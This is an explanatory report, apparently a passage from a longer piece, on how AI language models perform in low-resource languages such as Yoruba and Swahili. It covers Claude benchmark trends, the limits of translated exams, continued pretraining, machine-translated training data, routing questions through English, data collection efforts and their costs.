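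Text in other languages can lower that floor. If this text had a transfer weight of only 0.01 for Swahili in ATLAS, two trillion tokens of it would be worth 20 billion Swahili tokens, more than twice what repetition could provide. The penalty for limited text would fall from 0.49 to 0.31. Once a small language runs out of new text, its speakers therefore depend mainly on transfer for further improvement. That improvement could be uneven, because local facts transfer poorly.

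### Exam scores for successive Claude models

Anthropic has published comparable scores by language for several generations of its Claude models. Each score is the model's result on a translated version of MMLU as a percentage of its English result, so 80% means it got four answers right in that language for every five in English. The table combines Anthropic's results for its early models, the next ones, and the most recent. Sonnet is a mid-priced line of models, Haiku is a small, cheap line, and Fable 5.2 is the strongest model listed.

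| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 v2 (2024) | 96.9% | 89.3% | 85.9% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | 97.6% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Sonnet 4 (2025) | 97.5% | 95.8% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 76.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 98.2% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 3.5 (2024) | 94.6% | 80.1% | 72.9% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
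| Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 96.4% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Fable 5.2 (2026) | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

Every language is much closer to English than in 2024, and Yoruba has gained the most. But Sonnet's two big jumps in Yoruba each coincided with a change in testing. Sonnet 3.7 was the first of these models that Anthropic tested with extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and it scored 12 points higher than its predecessor. The 14-point jump between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came when Anthropic switched from a set of professional translations into 14 languages to Global-MMLU, which covers 42. Between those changes, Sonnet gained only 3 points in Yoruba.

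The changes in testing probably don't fully explain the 34-point rise in Haiku's Yoruba score between versions 4.5 and 5.5. Both tests are translations of the same English exam. A new translation and longer reasoning could plausibly add several points, but 34 would be surprising.

The improvement also reached some languages earlier than others. Between Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, cheap models released about a year apart, the Bengali score rose by 17.5 points and the Yoruba score by only 6.6. Both languages moved closer to English, but Yoruba fell further behind Bengali, with the gap growing from 27 to 38 points.

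Comparing models from the same period avoids the effects of changes in testing. The table shows how far the four newest models' scores in other languages fall below their English scores.

| Model | Spanish shortfall | Yoruba shortfall | Yoruba shortfall as a multiple of Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 1.9 points | 13.0 points | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
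| Fable 5.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 8 |

The stronger models have much smaller gaps, but Yoruba's shortfall is still five to eight times Spanish's. Parallel curves would produce a similar pattern, in which the difference shrinks but the ratio persists. The multiples are rough, especially for Fable 5.2, because rounding greatly affects a shortfall of 0.2 points.

Anthropic does not publish the size of these models, and the newer and more expensive ones may also have had more Yoruba text, better filters or more finetuning in Yoruba. So although the scores show that the gaps have narrowed, they don't establish that growth alone was the cause.

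### Real progress and tests near their ceiling

When a model gets almost every English question right, it can't improve much further in English, so other languages catch up even if progress in them is slow. Error rates show more clearly than scores whether this is happening. Anthropic's tables don't give the English accuracy behind the percentages, but suppose it was 90% for Sonnet 3.5 v2 and is 95% for Fable 5.2. Yoruba accuracy would then have risen from 58% to 94%. Sonnet would have made about four times as many errors in Yoruba as in English, and Fable only 1.3 times as many. Most of this narrowing must be real, since a ceiling in English can't by itself raise Yoruba accuracy.

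The size of the remaining gap is harder to know. If 4% of the questions had wrong answer keys, no model could be expected to score above about 96%. With those questions excluded, Fable would make 1 avoidable error per 100 questions in English and 2.4 in Yoruba, so the ratio of Yoruba to English errors would be 2.4 instead of 1.3.

Small testing choices matter more when scores are close to the maximum. The newest scores exclude questions that went unanswered or that Anthropic's safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the total for each score. If all the excluded questions were in Yoruba and counted as errors, Fable's relative score would drop from 98.5% to 96.8%, more than doubling its shortfall. Anthropic also ran the models at maximum reasoning effort, so users who choose a faster or cheaper setting may see larger gaps.

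Average scores on Global-MMLU now barely separate the best models. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports 94.0% for Fable 5.1, 93.6% for Fable 5 and 92.5% for Opus 5. Its June card reported 93.2% for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. Two runs of one model therefore differed by 0.4 points, as much as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did. On MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, Fable 5 scored 92.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 93.0%. These tests can no longer show whether a new model serves speakers of the covered languages better than the last one.

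Translated exams cover only part of what people need from a model. They mostly test knowledge that a model could have learned in English, the kind that seems to transfer best. They also don't measure how well a model handles Nigerian English, because their English questions are in a standard variety. The gap between standard and Nigerian English could therefore widen while Yoruba scores improve, even though many people use both Yoruba and Nigerian English.

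Tests based on local material leave slightly more room for improvement. INCLUDE draws questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages, and Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on it, compared with 93.2% on Global-MMLU. The difference may reflect weaker local knowledge, but the two tests also cover different languages and may differ in difficulty. Anthropic's June card gives only the average for INCLUDE, which could hide much lower scores in a few languages.

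## What can be done when a language has too little text

Once a model has trained on all the text available in a language with little of it, repeating that text soon stops helping. The developer can then start from a model that already handles other languages, translate training text from a language that has more, or pay for new text and speech. A service can also translate each question into English without changing the model. Most of these remedies work worst for the languages with the least text.

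### Further training of an existing model

Continued pretraining means training a finished multilingual model further on text in the target language. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training a new model from scratch on the target language alone, using 2-billion-parameter models and eight target languages. For continued pretraining, they started with a model trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages. This model predicted the target language better at first, but the new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

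Larger models reach this crossover later. The fitted formula is

C = 1,113,708 × N^1.65

where C is the training compute at which the new model catches up and N is the number of parameters. Since C is about 6 × N × D, the crossover comes at about 206 billion tokens for 2 billion parameters and 507 billion for 8 billion. (The paper also prints a constant nine times as large, which doesn't fit its own measurements.)

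Few languages have enough text to make training from scratch a real choice. The 770 million Swahili tokens in Longpre and colleagues' corpus would have to be repeated 187 times to reach 144 billion, and the formula does not account for repetition. For a low-resource language, further training of an existing model is almost always better. The comparison also leaves out the compute used on that model's first trillion tokens, which is reasonable only if someone else has already done that training.

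*AfriqueLLM* tested the method on 20 African languages, with about 25 billion tokens of further training. The table shows average test scores.

| Starting model | African languages, before | African languages, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
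| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

Scores rose even for languages with very little text. Oromo had only 93 million tokens, which were repeated four times in training, and Qwen 3 8B's average score in Oromo rose from 28.4 to 55.1.

The gains did not spread to languages outside the mixture. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 32.3 on Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof before further training on the 20 other languages, and 32.0 afterwards. When the researchers added text in 30 more languages, including these five, the score rose to 48.6 without lowering the average for the original 20, which stayed at 58.3.

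### What the model forgets

Further training changes the parameters that hold the model's earlier skills, so some of those skills get worse, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In the African experiments, Llama's English score fell 11% even though the new mixture included about a billion tokens of English. *Made in Hungary* (2026), which compares three Hungarian adaptations, found some loss on every benchmark except one.

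Other data in the mixture can partly make up for a shortage of text in a language. When Gemma 3 12B trained only on ordinary text, its score on African-language mathematics problems fell from 24.1 to 23.8. When the mixture also included two billion tokens of code and mathematics and a little translated text, the score rose to 30.9.

Some apparent forgetting after finetuning is only a change in how a model formats its answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), finetuning a model to reason in Greek lowered its average English score from 75.7 to 68.0. A small amount of extra training on answer formats raised it to 76.7. On general tests in Greek, the same training recovered only 4.1 of the 7.3 points lost.

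### A regional model for Southeast Asia

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes models that AI Singapore built from NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 models. AI Singapore pretrained the larger one, which has 120 billion parameters, on a further 33.5 billion tokens and then finetuned it. The scores below come from a regional test suite on which random guessing scores about zero.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 |
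|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The weakest languages gained most, but it is unclear how much of this came from the new text, because a teacher model with 550 billion parameters also corrected the model's answers during finetuning. Filipino improved even though the further pretraining included no dedicated Filipino text. The smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, trained on 150 billion tokens but gained less. Its average rose from 46.9 to 51.6.

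AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokenizer because changing it would have required changing parts of the trained model. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, the smaller model's tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as the one in an earlier SEA-LION model. Further training can therefore improve the answers, but speakers of these languages still face high costs and can fit less text in the context window.

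### A dialect with 30 million tokens

The evidence for dialects is less encouraging. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) trained nine models on 30 million tokens of Québec French and tested them on the meanings of 4,633 regional expressions. CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, improved from 27.5% to 35.7% when trained on formal text. The two models with the highest initial scores fell by 1.4 and 2.2 points.

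The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Doubling a mixed corpus to 60 million tokens raised CroissantLLM's score by only 0.1 points, while removing old literary works from the mixture lowered it by 5.4. Training only on informal text, such as forum posts and transcribed speech, lowered the scores of eight of the nine models. Khan and colleagues suspect that older books contain more of the traditional expressions the test covers, so the test may favour literature. Informal text might still help a model follow everyday conversation, but they did not test this.

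A developer who compared mixtures only by perplexity could have chosen the wrong one. When trained without the literary works, CroissantLLM had its best perplexity on held-out Québec text, 10.46 instead of 15.91, but its worst score on expressions in that comparison. Khan and colleagues attribute the better perplexity to the held-out text being easier.

CroissantLLM also got worse at standard French. Its reading-comprehension score fell from 56.2% to 37.7% after training on formal Québec text, although the test had only 178 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Training on a mix of formal and informal text gave a score of 40.8%. When Khan and colleagues replaced half of that mix with standard French, the score rose to 50.1% and the model kept its gains on regional expressions. They updated only a small set of added parameters, so fuller training might help the stronger models more.

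### Translated text for training

Machine translation can produce far more text than a small language has online. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of carefully filtered English web text into 36 languages. Their Maltese corpus is 182 times as large as the one in HPLT 3.0. For India, *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a corpus of 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 languages that also relies on translation from English to increase its size.

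Idahl and colleagues trained models with about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated or native web text. On standard tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher. They matched the final score of the models trained on native text after 28 billion tokens.

This doesn't show that translations are better than native text of the same quality. The English source had passed a much stricter filter than the native text, and Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could explain the gain. Many of the tests are also translations from English, which favours a model trained on translated text.

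Models trained on native text did better on local material. In Norwegian, they were ahead throughout training at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. Human raters also found the native-trained models more fluent in five of six languages, but the raters made only 482 comparisons, half of them in Swedish, and a language model acting as judge did not find the other models less fluent.

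*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) reviews research finding that machine translations tend to have less varied sentence structure than human translations, and a narrower range of words and word forms than text originally written in the language. Translation also keeps the subject of the original, so a Maltese translation of a page about American tax returns is still about American tax returns.

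Combining translated and native text seems to work best. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) pretrained models on translated text, then trained them further on up to 2.5 billion tokens of native text. These models predicted native text better than models trained on the same amount of native text alone. In Tamil, they also beat a model trained on 5 billion native tokens. Tasks that depend on culture, such as recognising abusive language, needed more native text. *TransBERT* (2026) summarises a Basque study in which translations from Spanish did not beat native text by themselves but helped when added to it.

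Nobody has shown that training on machine-translated text works for the smallest languages. Idahl and colleagues tested none of the languages whose corpora grew most. Translation systems are also usually poor in languages with few translated sentences to learn from, and their errors become part of the next model's training text.

### Answering through English

Translating each question into English and the answer back requires no training. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the first step with DeepSeek-V3.1 on Global-MMLU.

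| Language | Question asked directly | Question translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% |

Korean is an outlier, with 36.1% and 84.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too little Korean, but a fault in the prompt or in how they extracted the answers is more likely, because a different Korean prompt gave 77.6% in a related comparison.

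These questions were originally written in English, so translating them back into English partly restores the original wording and probably exaggerates the benefit. The newest models also have less to gain from translation, since Claude Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is already 98.5% of its English score.

Even after text is translated into English, a model can be much less accurate on it than on text originally written in English. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), translating Romanian claims into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 17.9% to 50.5%, compared with 80% on English claims. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) traced a substantial share of wrong answers to translation mistakes when models reasoned in English about questions in other languages.

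Translating local questions into English can make a model's answers worse. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of culturally grounded tasks, accuracy was 8.08% lower with English translations than with the original prompts. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that, for every language tested, GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language. Searching the English web may not help much either. *MSQA* (2026), which used locally written questions, found direct evidence in English for only 43 of 913 non-English questions.

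Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated a model's skill in a language from its access to local knowledge. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages on general questions and on questions about a particular country, each in the local language and in English. They then calculated

knowledge gap = local gap − general gap

Each gap on the right is the model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English, adjusted for question difficulty. The local gap uses questions about the country, and the general gap uses the remaining questions.

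The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the reported combinations of model and language. In Telugu and Nepali, the general gap averaged −1.22 log-odds and the local gap −0.27. A model that answered half of each type of question correctly in English would get about 23% of the general questions and 43% of the local ones right in the local language. English still gave better answers on local questions, but by a much smaller margin. In Arabic, Chinese, French and Japanese, the local gap was +0.22, so a model that scored 50% on local questions in English would score about 55% in the local language.

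These results suggest translating general questions from small languages into English and asking local questions directly in large languages. But native speakers had checked the translations that Zhang and colleagues used, so unchecked translation in an app would probably do worse. A user who doesn't read English also can't easily tell when a fluent answer is based on a mistranslated question.

### Collecting new text and speech

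If knowledge exists only in a community's own language, someone has to record it or obtain it from its owners, which is slow. Massey University's *AI speaks English* describes how Surangika Ranathunga and colleagues spent three years building a collection of more than 100,000 parallel sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English. At 15 words per sentence, that is about 1.5 million words in each language, far too few to pretrain a model. These sentences can still help a translation system, which Sri Lanka's government is considering building. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that the Togolese state has asked citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations.

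Sixty organisations announced a joint goal on September 21, 2026, to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI in their own language and voice within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank, and African and Indian language groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat.

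The signatories of the Gates Foundation's joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, committed to very little. They promised to work on open data, benchmarks, usable tools and safe deployment, and to report their progress. The statement includes no sums of money, list of languages or minimum quality, and it gives no signatory a specific task. The coalition plans to work out its structure and governance over the following year. Meta and Alibaba, whose open models were among those adapted in the African experiments, are not among the signatories.

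The statement also calls for consent, open licences, data sovereignty and local ownership, which can conflict. Suppose a village records its elders' stories and releases them under a fully open licence. Any company may then train on the recordings without paying, and the village can't easily remove them from a trained model if it changes its mind. A licence that requires permission for each use would keep the village in control, but fewer developers would use the recordings. Ranathunga raises a related concern about Sri Lankans' data going to overseas systems they do not control. The statement offers no contract terms that would settle such cases.

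### Cost and dependence on large developers

Once a good open model exists, training it further takes a moderate amount of computing. At the efficiency that *AfriqueLLM* reports, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens would take roughly 1,000 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, or about 40 hours per billion tokens. Further pretraining of SEA-LION's larger model took about 6,000 hours on a newer chip. Translating text with a large model takes much more computing per token. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) reports about 750 H100 hours per billion tokens. Idahl and colleagues' small specialised translators need far less computing, but the models trained on their translations were less fluent.

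| Remedy | Main cost | Languages it suits | Dependence on large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | thousands of chip-hours | about 100 million tokens or more | needs an open model and inherits its tokenizer |
| Translated training text | hundreds of chip-hours per billion tokens | those with a good translator and some native text | lower with open translators |
| Answering through English | two translations per exchange | small languages, for general questions | needs a strong English model |
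| New collection | years of speakers' time | any, including those with almost no text | low for collection, high if only their models use the data |

Further training lets a regional group choose its own mixture, but the starting model still matters a lot. Qwen 3 4B scored 31.5 on the African tests, and adapting it raised the score to 54.9. Its successor, Qwen 3.5 4B, scored 46.0 before any adaptation, probably in part because Alibaba had included more African languages. Alibaba's new release thus brought more than half the improvement that the researchers got by adapting the older model.
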